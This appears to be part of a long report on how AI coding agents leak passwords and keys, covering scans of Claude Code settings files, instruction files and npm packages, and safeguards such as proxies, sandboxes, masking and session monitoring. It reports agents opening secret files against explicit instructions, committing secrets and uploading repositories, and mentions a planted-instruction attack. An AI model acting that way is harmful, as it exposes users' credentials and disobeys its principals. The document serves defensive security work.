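GitGuardian notes that the fall in Claude Code's rate coincided with the release of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 model in late September. A better model may well have helped, but the rate had peaked before the release. The users were also changing quickly, since Claude Code went from 22 public commits in January to over two million in December. Later adopters may have been more careful or worked on different projects.

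Claude Code's commits contained about 0.9% of the year's new leaked secrets, or roughly 260,000. Even if Claude Code caused all of those leaks, it would account for less than 4% of the increase since 2024.

### How an approval becomes a leak

The security company Apiiro described a leak in November 2026 that has much more to do with the design of one agent. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) explains how it works. Suppose Dana's agent has read the production password, finds the database's address in the code, and wants to check that the database is running. It proposes this command (the values are invented, as before):

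```
PGPASSWORD=heron-41-lattice psql -h db.example.com -c "SELECT 1"
```

The first part passes the password to psql, a common database program. If Dana answers "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the approval as a rule, which can be either a pattern that covers many commands, such as everything that begins with `npm test`, or the exact command. If the rule is the exact command, Claude Code writes the password in plain text to `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder.

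Claude Code tries to keep this file out of Git, the system that records a project's history. When it first writes the file inside a repository, it adds the file to a list that Git ignores on that computer. The list belongs to Dana's user account and isn't copied with the project, so Git may include the file if a colleague copies the project to another laptop. Git may also include it if Dana later turns an ordinary folder into a repository. Once somebody commits the file, Git tracks it regardless of the list, and each new approval can end up in the next commit.

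The agent may also make that commit. Apiiro traced the file's history in 1,105 repositories and found that a commit listing Claude as co-author had changed it in 539 of them. Apiiro concludes that Claude often commits the file itself. That is plausible, but a co-author line doesn't show whether the agent chose to include the file or the developer told it to commit everything in the folder.

According to KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026), Apiiro compared 16 coding agents, and only Claude Code wrote the full approved command to a project file by default. Apiiro's figures are therefore a poor guide to the other 15.

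### What Apiiro counted

Press reports give several totals for this leak. The fullest breakdown is in IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026), a Japanese article on Apiiro's search of public GitHub from 1 to 3 November.

| Where the secrets were | Files or repositories | Secrets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current copies of the local settings file | 1,122 of 104,185 copies | 1,379 |
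| Older versions of that file only | 509 repositories | 734 |
| Shared settings files, session transcripts and other places | Includes 298 of 76,011 shared settings files | 426 |
| Total | 1,994 repositories | 2,539 |

The 426 is the total minus the first two rows. InfoQ gives 1,122 secrets in local settings files and 1,160 elsewhere, which adds up to only 2,282. The 1,122 is the number of files, and replacing it with the 1,379 secrets in those files gives 2,539. TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) reports that two popular scanners missed 215 of about 1,100 secrets, but those figures also count files.

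About 1.1% of the public copies contained a secret. This isn't the share of Claude Code users who leaked one, because most users' files should never become public, and it's a poor estimate for files on private laptops. KIberblick reports that one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a secret, but fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes did. The file grows each time a user gives a permanent approval, so someone who has used Claude Code daily for a year probably has a much higher than 1.1% chance of having a password in their file.

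Apiiro counted a value as a secret if it had the format of a known type of key, or if it was a password or token next to the address of a public server. An AI reviewer also had to agree that it was a secret. Apiiro didn't try to use any of the secrets, so the number that still worked is unknown. One company it notified confirmed that its key had been live.

Many of the others probably worked as well. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. The secrets in Apiiro's search had been exposed more recently, for less than about seven months in half the affected repositories.

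Ordinary scanners would have missed many of the 1,122 files. IT Post reports that gitleaks flagged 564 of them and TruffleHog flagged 643. Such tools are good at recognising keys with a fixed format, but a password such as heron-41-lattice looks like any other text in a command.

### Anthropic's response

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on 7 November on the forum Hacker News, which is unrelated to the news site The Hacker News. He acknowledged that Claude Code had not been removing secrets from saved commands and said the team was "looking into what we can do to prevent this". One idea was to build a basic secret scanner into Claude Code. KIberblick reported that there was no date for a fix as of 8 November.

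TechSpot also quotes Cherny as saying the cases arose when "the files were manually created and checked in". That is hard to reconcile with the 539 repositories where Claude co-authored a change to the file, unless he meant that a person had added the file first and Claude only updated it, which Apiiro's figure doesn't rule out.

He recommended auto mode instead of long lists of approvals. Another user replied that auto mode could still save sensitive commands to the settings files. Cherny called this a "good catch".

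Users had been reporting the problem to Anthropic through Claude Code's public bug tracker since August 2025. According to TechSpot, the tracker automatically closed all of those reports after 60 days without activity. A security professional had also written on the site ironPeak about accidentally committing the file, which contained database passwords and API keys.

### Settings files in published packages

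The same file can leak even without a public repository. Developers share JavaScript code through npm, a public registry of software packages, and a package can include every file in the project folder that the developer doesn't exclude.

TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that Lakera, a security company, looked for the file in about 46,500 npm packages and found it in 428. Of these files, 33 contained credentials, spread over 30 packages. SecurityBrief's *Claude Code can leak secrets in public npm packages* (2026) credits the finding to Check Point, which agreed to buy Lakera in 2025, so both articles describe the same scan.

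The rate is one in 13 settings files, or about one in 1,550 packages. TechTalks uses the first figure and calls the credentials "live". Lakera, as quoted by Endor Labs, refers only to "credentials", and nothing in these accounts indicates that Lakera tested whether they worked.

One in 13 is also about seven times Apiiro's rate of 1.1% for the same kind of file. The npm sample is small, but sampling error alone would put the true rate between roughly 5% and 11%, still far above Apiiro's. Lakera may have counted values that Apiiro's stricter definition excluded, such as passwords for a developer's own machine. People who publish packages may also use the agent more heavily, and they need a token to publish.

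### Secrets that people write into instruction files

Claude Code wrote the settings files itself, whereas people usually write the instruction files. Instruction files load automatically, so a secret in one goes to the model provider in every session.

Radware's *The New .env* describes a scan of about 100,000 such files in some 45,000 public repositories. A broad text search found possible secrets in 24,441 files. A small Claude model then checked each file, and Radware's staff reviewed those it accepted. This left about 100 working-format secrets for outside services and about 300 weaker ones, such as passwords for test databases.

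That is roughly one serious secret per 1,000 files. Radware's summary gives a higher figure, "about 0.7%", for AGENT.md, a common file type, but this includes weak secrets. Only 24 of the 14,289 AGENT.md files, or about 0.2%, had a serious one. The scan also left out two of the best-known instruction files, Claude Code's CLAUDE.md and the AGENTS.md (with an S) that Codex reads, so their rate could be different.

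Unlike Apiiro, Radware tested some of the keys, using free requests that changed nothing. Of those it could test conclusively, 60% still worked, including passwords for production databases. Radware doesn't say how many it tested.

Radware also found signs of an AI author in only 10% to 16% of the commits that introduced a secret. The true share could be higher, since agents don't always leave a sign, but typically a developer seems to have pasted in a working key so that the agent could run the program. In two thirds of the affected repositories, the key appeared in none of the project's other documentation. These developers apparently knew not to publish a key in a setup guide, but treated the instruction file as a private note.

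### A test that counted what agents sent

Roleke's *LLM Coding Agents Are Munching Your Secrets* (2025) describes a controlled test of what agents do inside a session, using secrets planted in six projects. Every agent sent secrets to its provider on the setup request, but the test's four other prompts are more informative about everyday work.

One prompt told the agent to invent its own task, and another asked it to add a small feature. Neither mentioned configuration, and the agents sent far fewer secrets in response. Even so, when they invented their own task, every agent sent at least one secret from each of five projects. Claude Code and GPT-5-nano sent none from the sixth project, Open-Locker.

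Roleke then repeated the setup request with a warning not to leak any secrets. Compared with the run without the warning, GPT-5 sent somewhat fewer secrets, but Claude Code sent more. The agents may not have treated opening a file as leaking it, since they routinely read files as they work and nothing in the session tells them that the contents leave the laptop. That doesn't explain why they still opened some .env or .yml files after the last prompt, which asked for a small feature and told them never to open files of either type.

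These results are more relevant to the November leak than any scan of public code, but they don't show how often agents leak secrets in ordinary use. Every project had realistic secrets in the usual files, whereas many real projects have none or keep them elsewhere. Six projects is also a small sample. Roleke sells Turtosa, a gateway that removes secrets from messages before they reach the provider, so it had a reason to choose tasks that agents would do badly on. But the code and data are public, so a sceptic could rerun the test.

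The bigger problem is that the models are out of date. Roleke published in October 2025, when Claude Code ran on Sonnet 4.5 and Codex on GPT-5. Both companies have replaced those models several times since, so the results are best read as historical. AE Studio's more recent forum experiment, in which GPT-6.1 Sol never revealed its token, suggests that some newer models are good at protecting a secret they have been told about. It doesn't show whether they would avoid opening a file full of secrets they didn't need. Opening such a file was the first mistake in the November case.

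### What public scans miss

Endor Labs estimates that an agent can leak the same secret in four ways during one task, and that only one of them leaves a trace in the repository. In a hypothetical month, a company's agents run 10,000 sessions, read a secret they don't need in 300 of them, and copy one into public code in three of those 300. A perfect scan of public code would find three leaks and miss the other 297. If the agents read unneeded secrets twice as often the next month but still published only three, the scan would show no change.

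Text scans also miss the screenshots in PixelLeak, and repository scans would not have found the keys that thieves took from model hosts in the Dragos study.

Private code is another large gap in the evidence. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored in 2025, compared with 5.6% of the public ones. Its customers aren't a random sample of companies, and internal repositories may be older and larger, but the difference is big enough that public code is probably a poor guide to companies' internal code. In the same data, 28% of incidents happened entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira.

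GitGuardian also has some evidence of how many secrets an agent could find on a computer. In late 2025, malicious software called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through npm packages and collected secrets from the computers that installed them. GitGuardian examined what it had taken from 6,943 machines. About 30% had more than ten secrets and 5% had more than 100. Over half of the machines were build servers, so a typical laptop could have more or fewer. Still, an agent that prints every environment variable or opens every settings file on a developer's computer has a fair chance of finding a working secret.

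Nearly everyone who publishes these figures sells a product meant to prevent leaks. GitGuardian sells secret scanning, Apiiro and Endor Labs sell software security, Radware sells protection for AI agents, and Roleke sells the gateway. This is little reason to think they invented their counts, and several describe their methods in enough detail for a competitor to check them. Their commercial interest is easier to see in which figure they put first. Radware's summary leads with the 0.7% that includes test passwords, and GitGuardian's headline is that Claude Code's commits leaked twice as often across 2025, although its monthly figures show the difference had disappeared by December.

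## What would have prevented this leak?

Dana's leak depended on a series of conditions. The production password and the HR token were on the laptop, and nothing stopped the agent from printing every environment variable. The values then entered the context window, and the agent's program sent them to the model provider. The agent could also have copied them into a comment or a commit. The reported case may have involved one more condition, because no correction seems to have lasted from one session to the next.

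The table shows where the common safeguards act on this chain.

| Safeguard | Link it acts on | Would it have kept Dana's secrets from the model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No production secrets on the laptop | Secrets on the machine | Yes |
| Short-lived credentials | Secrets on the machine | No, but the HR token would have expired |
| Credential proxy | Secrets on the machine | Yes, if Dana also removed the originals |
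| Permitted-variables list | Broad read | Yes for `env`, no for files |
| Sandbox | Broad read, sending onward | Only with extra settings |
| Command rule | Broad read | Only if it covered `env` |
| Human approval | Broad read | Perhaps |
| Written instructions | Broad read, no lasting correction | Perhaps |
| Masking | Values shown to the model | Only if it recognised both values |
| Commit scanning | Sending onward | No |
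| Session monitoring | No lasting correction | No, but it could have prevented a repeat |

When an agent uses a cloud model, any password the model reads has already been sent to the provider's servers. A safeguard that acts after that can still keep the password out of a public repository.

### Keeping production secrets off the laptop

If Dana keeps passwords out of an agent's reach, no agent can expose them, whatever command it runs. This safeguard also covers leaks that the model didn't cause. Sonar, which sells code-checking software, describes how a security researcher caught xAI's coding agent, Grok Build, uploading developers' entire Git repositories to cloud storage. The traffic included a decoy key and a database password from a .env file. A rule about which commands the model may run would probably not have helped, because the agent's program seems to have made the upload without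 a command from the model.

Developers still need something to test against, usually a practice database and a test account. eve.gd (2026), a personal blog post, calls it "totally naive" to expect this everywhere. Smaller services often have no test mode, and building an imitation takes a lot of time and may miss unusual cases. Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* also notes that developers need secrets to work on connections to other companies' services, which is why it values separate credentials for development and production. Even if both credentials open the same real service, the company can cancel the one on the laptop without taking its product offline.

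These objections matter for someone working on the HR connection that day, but they don't justify leaving the token in Dana's profile for months afterwards. Dana could have kept it in a password manager and loaded it only for the HR tests, which would have taken perhaps a minute each time.

### Credentials that expire

A company can also issue credentials that expire after an hour and work for only one task. This doesn't stop an agent from printing a token, but it limits how long the token is useful to anyone else. Dana loaded the HR token last spring, so a one-hour token would have expired long before the review.

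Expiry also works when nobody notices the leak. Sonar cites a Verizon figure of 94 days for the median time to deal with a secret leaked in a public repository. But even an hour gives an automated attack enough time, and at least one seen earlier tried stolen keys within ten seconds.

In an interview in *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (Zorz, 2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, warns against the common mistake of keeping a refresh token in the same environment as a short-lived token. Many systems issue both, and a program can exchange the refresh token for a new short-lived token whenever the old one expires. The `env` command prints both, so the short lifetime gives little protection. Thakker recommends tying each token to the machine that requested it, so that a copy doesn't work anywhere else.

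The main drawback is needing a system to issue the credentials. Some services accept only a fixed key, and Thakker says a proxy is the only way to keep such a key from the agent.

### A proxy that holds the credential

A credential proxy is a separate program that adds a password or token to a request after it leaves the agent. Suppose Dana wants an agent to run the HR tests. The test program sends its request to the proxy without the real token. The proxy checks which agent is making the request and whether that agent is allowed to make it. If so, the proxy adds the token, forwards the request to the HR system and returns the answer to the agent, which never has the token.

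Anthropic uses this method in the web version of Claude Code. According to its *Beyond permission prompts*, the Git program inside the sandbox has only a credential with limited powers. A proxy outside the sandbox checks this credential and the contents of each request, for example to confirm that the agent is sending changes only to the branch the user chose. The proxy then attaches the real GitHub token.

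A proxy protects the token but not what the token gives access to. If the agent asks for 400 employees' records and the proxy allows it, the records enter its context window. Thakker says proxies fail when they attach credentials to any request an agent makes, or when all agents share one credential and look identical in the logs. A secret store on the agent's own machine doesn't help much, because it has "only moved" the secret.

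Databases take more work, since they don't usually communicate the way web services do. Dana's company would need a proxy built for its kind of database, and somebody would have to keep it running.

### A short list of permitted variables

Dana's review needed one setting, REVIEW_SERVER, and neither of the two secrets. A permitted-variables list passes on only the variables that the developer names. Using an option that Vaughan documents, Dana could add this to Codex's settings:

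```
[shell_environment_policy]
include_only = ["PATH", "HOME", "REVIEW_SERVER"]
```

The agent could still run `env`, but it would see only this, plus perhaps a few harmless variables that the shell adds:

```
PATH=/usr/local/bin:/usr/bin:/bin
HOME=/home/dana
REVIEW_SERVER=build-07
```

The next table compares the list with a proxy, assuming Dana has given both secrets to the proxy and left placeholders in the environment.

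| Variable | No safeguard | Permitted-variables list | Credential proxy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REVIEW_SERVER | build-07 | build-07 | build-07 |
| PROD_DB_PASSWORD | heron-41-lattice | Absent | held-by-proxy |
| HR_API_TOKEN | invented-7qk2 | Absent | held-by-proxy |

The agent can finish the code review with either the list alone or the proxy. A program that needs the HR system works only with the proxy, which replaces the placeholder with the real token. For a code review, the list is the better choice because it takes one line and needs no extra software.

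Bernstein applies its list before the agent starts, so the agent's own program doesn't receive variables that aren't on the list either. This also keeps them out of error messages and crash reports, which may end up on a dashboard the whole team can see.

Some developers block certain variable names instead of listing the permitted ones, but a block list is easier to get wrong. *Codex CLI Secrets Defence* (Vaughan, 2026) gives a sample block list with the pattern `PASSWORD`. Without asterisks, that pattern matches only a variable with that exact name, so on its own it would let `PROD_DB_PASSWORD` through. *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* (Vaughan, 2026), published two months later, uses `*PASSWORD*`, which would catch it. Neither pattern would catch a password stored in `LEGACY_LOGIN`. Both samples also cut the inherited variables to a basic set first, which is more reliable than blocking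 names.

Somebody has to update a permitted list as projects change. Codex also applies its default name filter before it checks the list, so adding HR_API_TOKEN to the list would not be enough to let it through. The program would then report "authentication failed" with no indication that Codex had removed the token, and a developer could easily spend an afternoon looking for the cause.

The list doesn't cover files, so the agent can still open a .env file that contains the same password. The variables can also return if a command starts a login shell, a command-line session that reloads the user's profile. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a setting that forbids login shells. Vaughan reported in July 2026 that Codex itself was saving API keys in plain text in a snapshot of the shell, and advised users to restrict access to the folder containing it.

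### What a sandbox blocks

Sandboxes mostly exist to contain an agent that an attacker has tricked. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three things a sandbox must block: connections to unapproved addresses, changes to files outside the project folder, and changes to the agent's own configuration files.

None of the three mandatory controls would have stopped Dana's leak. Printing variables doesn't change any files, and the sandbox has to allow the connection to the model provider for the agent to work at all. Limiting what the agent can read and supplying only the secrets a task needs would have helped, but NVIDIA lists these controls as recommended rather than mandatory. That ranking makes sense against a thief, who has to send the secret somewhere, but the recommended controls matter more for an accidental leak to the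 provider. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows*, a summary for the university's developers, repeats the ranking and calls the mandatory controls "non-negotiables", so a team that adopted only those would still be exposed to this kind of leak.

Sandboxes also tend to put few limits on what an agent can read. Arrange Act Assert, a programming site, warns that Claude Code's sandbox restricts writing well by default but still lets commands read sensitive files. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* describes a similar default for that company's agent, which may read every folder if its list of readable folders is empty.

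Since version 2.1.187, developers have been able to close this gap with Claude Code's sandbox settings for credentials, which block reads of named files and remove named variables before each sandboxed command. If Dana had listed PROD_DB_PASSWORD and HR_API_TOKEN there, `env` would have printed ten lines and no secrets. But Dana would have had to remember both names, and the HR token was a problem because Dana had forgotten it.

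A container, which gives the agent a separate environment with its own files and variables, protects better against forgotten secrets. It normally doesn't load the developer's profile, so the old HR token would have stayed outside. A .env file in the project folder would usually still be available inside the container. Anthropic rates the setup effort for a development container as medium, compared with minimal or low for the sandbox that covers only commands.

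In the cloud version of Codex, secrets that the user configures are available while the system installs the project's software, but OpenAI removes them before the agent starts work. The agent therefore can't print them by running `env`. This works well for code review, but not for tasks in which the agent has to log in to something.

Limits on network access still help with the later steps of a leak. A sandbox that blocked GitHub, for instance, would have prevented the public screenshots in PixelLeak, although it would also have stopped the agent from posting its review.

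### Rules and approvals before a command runs

A command rule is a check that the agent's program makes before it carries out a tool call. The rule applies in every session and doesn't rely on the model's judgement. If somebody at the affected company had turned the first warning about configuration files into a rule, the agent wouldn't have needed to remember the warning.

However, the rule has to cover the right command. A sample configuration from Inventive HQ stops Claude Code from reading .env files, credentials.json and several kinds of key file, and blocks commands such as `curl` that can send data to other computers. It has no rule against `env`, so Dana could have copied the whole list and still lost both secrets. Command rules and sandboxes also have known weaknesses. A permitted program can sometimes do what a rule forbids, and software flaws can let a program escape its limits.

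Human approval can catch a command that nobody thought to forbid, if the reviewer is paying attention. NVIDIA warns that developers who must approve many actions get used to approving them without looking. It also says a program should never save approvals for risky actions.

Reducing the number of permission prompts should make the remaining ones more useful. According to Inventive HQ, Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut these prompts by 84% in its internal use. If Dana had been getting 50 prompts a day, that would leave eight, few enough to read. But sandboxing could also let `env` run without a prompt.

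OpenAI lets users hand approvals to a second AI agent, which looks for signs of data theft and for "credential probing", meaning attempts to find passwords and keys. But this agent checks only actions that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox, so Codex would probably run `env` inside the sandbox without its review.

Written instructions are the easiest safeguard to add and can cover situations that no rule anticipates, but they are also the least dependable because agents follow them unevenly. According to the title of eve.gd's post, Claude Code can transmit .env files "even if you tell it not to". An instruction file can also add to the risk if somebody pastes a working key into it, as Radware found people doing. An instruction such as "request single variables by name" is still worth adding because it tells the agent how to finish the job, but a company shouldn't rely on it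 to protect a production password.

### Masking secrets in the output

Masking replaces a secret with a marker such as [REDACTED]. It would let Dana's agent run `env` and read the server's address without seeing the password. This works only if the masking program detects the secret and replaces it before the output reaches the model.

Some tools look for secrets in known formats. Sonar says its scanner recognises more than 450 patterns from 248 cloud services and takes about a tenth of a second per file. Like the scanners that missed many of the files Apiiro found, it could easily overlook a password such as heron-41-lattice. Depending on the agent, Sonar's plugins check the user's prompt, the files the agent reads, or both. Sonar doesn't mention the output of commands, so the plugins may not check what `env` prints.

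Other tools look for exact values that the user has registered as secret. This works for a password in any format, but only if the tool has the value and the output contains it unchanged. An @ sign in a password, for example, usually appears as %40 inside a database address. The tool can also remove too much when a value is short. If a test password is "admin", it may blank out every "admin" in a file and leave the agent with text it can't use.

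The filter's position matters just as much, because to prevent Dana's leak it would have to be between the command and the model. In Dotenvx's *Redact environment variable secrets in Claude Code*, the developer starts Claude Code through another program, which gives it the real variables and replaces matching values in whatever Claude Code prints. That keeps a password off the screen and out of any log of the screen. It doesn't appear to filter what Claude Code sends to Anthropic, since the agent has already received the real values by the time it prints anything.

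Sonar argues that catching secrets should be left to a separate scanner rather than the model that is about to transmit them. Dana's case supports this, because the model could recognise the password only after receiving it. However, masking is best used as a second layer, because one missed value is enough to cause a leak and nobody can list every secret format in advance.

### Scanning commits and monitoring sessions

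Scanning commits for secrets would not have caught the leak to the provider, but it is still worthwhile because an agent might later save a permanent copy of a secret in a commit. Sonar's scanner can block a merge request that contains a recognised secret, but on a public project the secret is already visible by then. Scanning on the developer's computer before the commit is safer.

Session monitoring also acts too late to keep the password from the model, but it can shorten the time until someone replaces the password. It can also help prevent repeat leaks. If an administrator had seen the agent reading an entire configuration file in the first of ten sessions, the company could have removed the secrets or added a rule before the second. This works only if someone reads the alert and has the authority to change the settings.

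NordLayer's AI Scout has at least one function that could help before a leak. According to Foroudian, the tool maps the outside services and skills available to each coding agent. An administrator could notice that a code review agent is connected to an HR system and ask why.

AI Scout gets its records from session files on the laptop. TrendAI, another security company, gets records of Claude Code sessions from Anthropic's service for business customers (Veloso, 2026, *TrendAI adds Claude session visibility for security teams*). Security teams can then view prompts and tool calls alongside login and network records, which could help them check whether anybody used a leaked token. The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) points out that Anthropic's records don't include settings on the laptop or activity with other companies' models. A company whose developers use several agents would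 therefore also need monitoring on the laptops.

A monitoring product that keeps more text is better at detecting leaks, but it also stores more secrets. By default, Grafana's monitoring software records only details such as the model, the tool names and the timing. Those details would show that Dana's agent used its command tool at 10:00, but not that the command was `env`. 1Password's *Data collection and privacy* describes a product that mostly counts messages and never reads them. It can help a company learn who uses AI tools, but it would not help find this leak.

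A company can easily misjudge what its monitoring stores. Codex's monitoring is off by default, and when a company turns it on, the text of user prompts is hidden unless configured otherwise. But the records also include a snippet of each tool's output, which is where Dana's password would be. A company that wants the full text can still limit who can read it. Foroudian says AI Scout's enterprise plan lets customers use their own database or host the product themselves.

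### The insider-threat argument

Many of these safeguards limit what an agent can reach without trying to improve its intentions. McDaniel defends that approach by comparing agents with insiders. Older definitions of an insider threat assumed a person who wanted revenge or money. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now includes harm that someone causes "intentionally or unintentionally", and the standards body NIST includes people who misuse their access "wittingly or unwittingly". The CERT division at Carnegie Mellon University added unintentional acts to its definition in 2017. These definitions all involve legitimate access or inside knowledge, along with the potential to do harm, and Dana's agent had both.

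McDaniel notes that Microsoft also described agents as "your newest insiders" in October 2026. GitGuardian, McDaniel's employer, says the GitLost incident began with instructions planted by an attacker, but that the agent's excessive access determined how much the attacker could reach.

CISA, NIST and CERT had people in mind, though, and a test based on access alone might also cover a backup program that has an administrator's password. The backup program does the same thing every night, whereas an agent chooses at each step which access to use. In that respect it is more like an employee. The comparison doesn't extend to measures that depend on a person's past or loyalties, such as interviews with former employers.

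The practice of giving each insider only the access the job requires also applies to agents. Thakker recommends that an agent have its own identity, and that each request also carry the identity of the person who asked for the work. The agent may then do only what both it and that person are permitted to do. Suppose Dana, who has access to the code, the production database and the HR system, uses a review agent that may only read code and post comments. If the agent requested access to the HR system, the request would fail despite Dana's own access, and the logs would show both names.

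McDaniel points out that an agent with a carefully limited identity can still find Dana's token in a .env file or an old log and use that instead. The HR system then couldn't distinguish the agent from Dana. A separate identity therefore works only if the company also keeps Dana's credentials out of the agent's reach.

### Makers' defaults or employers' access

People who study these leaks disagree about whether the agent's maker or the employer should do the most to prevent them. One argument for the maker is that most users probably never open the settings, so a default that hides secrets protects even people who have never heard of the problem. Codex's default filter, for example, would have removed Dana's HR token. The maker is also the only party that can fix a fault in its own product, such as Claude Code saving approved commands with the passwords in them.

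Strict defaults also break some programs, and makers compete on how smoothly their agents work. Early versions of Codex passed only a basic set of variables to commands, but OpenAI later changed the default to the full environment, except for variables whose names its filter catches. A maker can't know which of a user's variables a program needs. It also can't tell whether PROD_DB_PASSWORD opens a database of real customers or is left over from a training course.

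Dana's employer could find that out, and it decides whether the password is on the laptop. Removing the password makes every agent safer, including all eleven on NordLayer's list and any that a developer installs next month. This is the strongest reason to put most of the responsibility for this leak on the employer. It also fits the insider comparison, since companies don't usually expect a recruitment agency to decide which doors a new employee can open.

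According to Anthropic, environment variables in an administrator's settings for Claude Code override the same variables from a user's settings, a project's settings or the terminal. An administrator who knew the variable's name could therefore set PROD_DB_PASSWORD to an empty value for the whole company, and `env` would print the name without the password. This would also break any program Dana runs through the agent that needs the password.

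NVIDIA divides responsibility in a similar way. It wants companies to block access to sensitive files in a way no user can override, and it holds the maker responsible for clearing out old sandboxes, which collect secrets over time. It leaves the user with the risk of inaccurate AI output. That seems hard on Dana, who asked for a code review and had no particular reason to expect the agent to search for passwords.

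The employer could have prevented this leak most easily, by keeping two credentials out of a profile file. But many developers work alone or for companies with no security staff, so they have nobody to write an access policy and depend on whatever the maker ships. Extending Codex's default filter to names containing PASSWORD would have removed the other secret from Dana's output too. Some logins would then have failed, and the error message should explain why.
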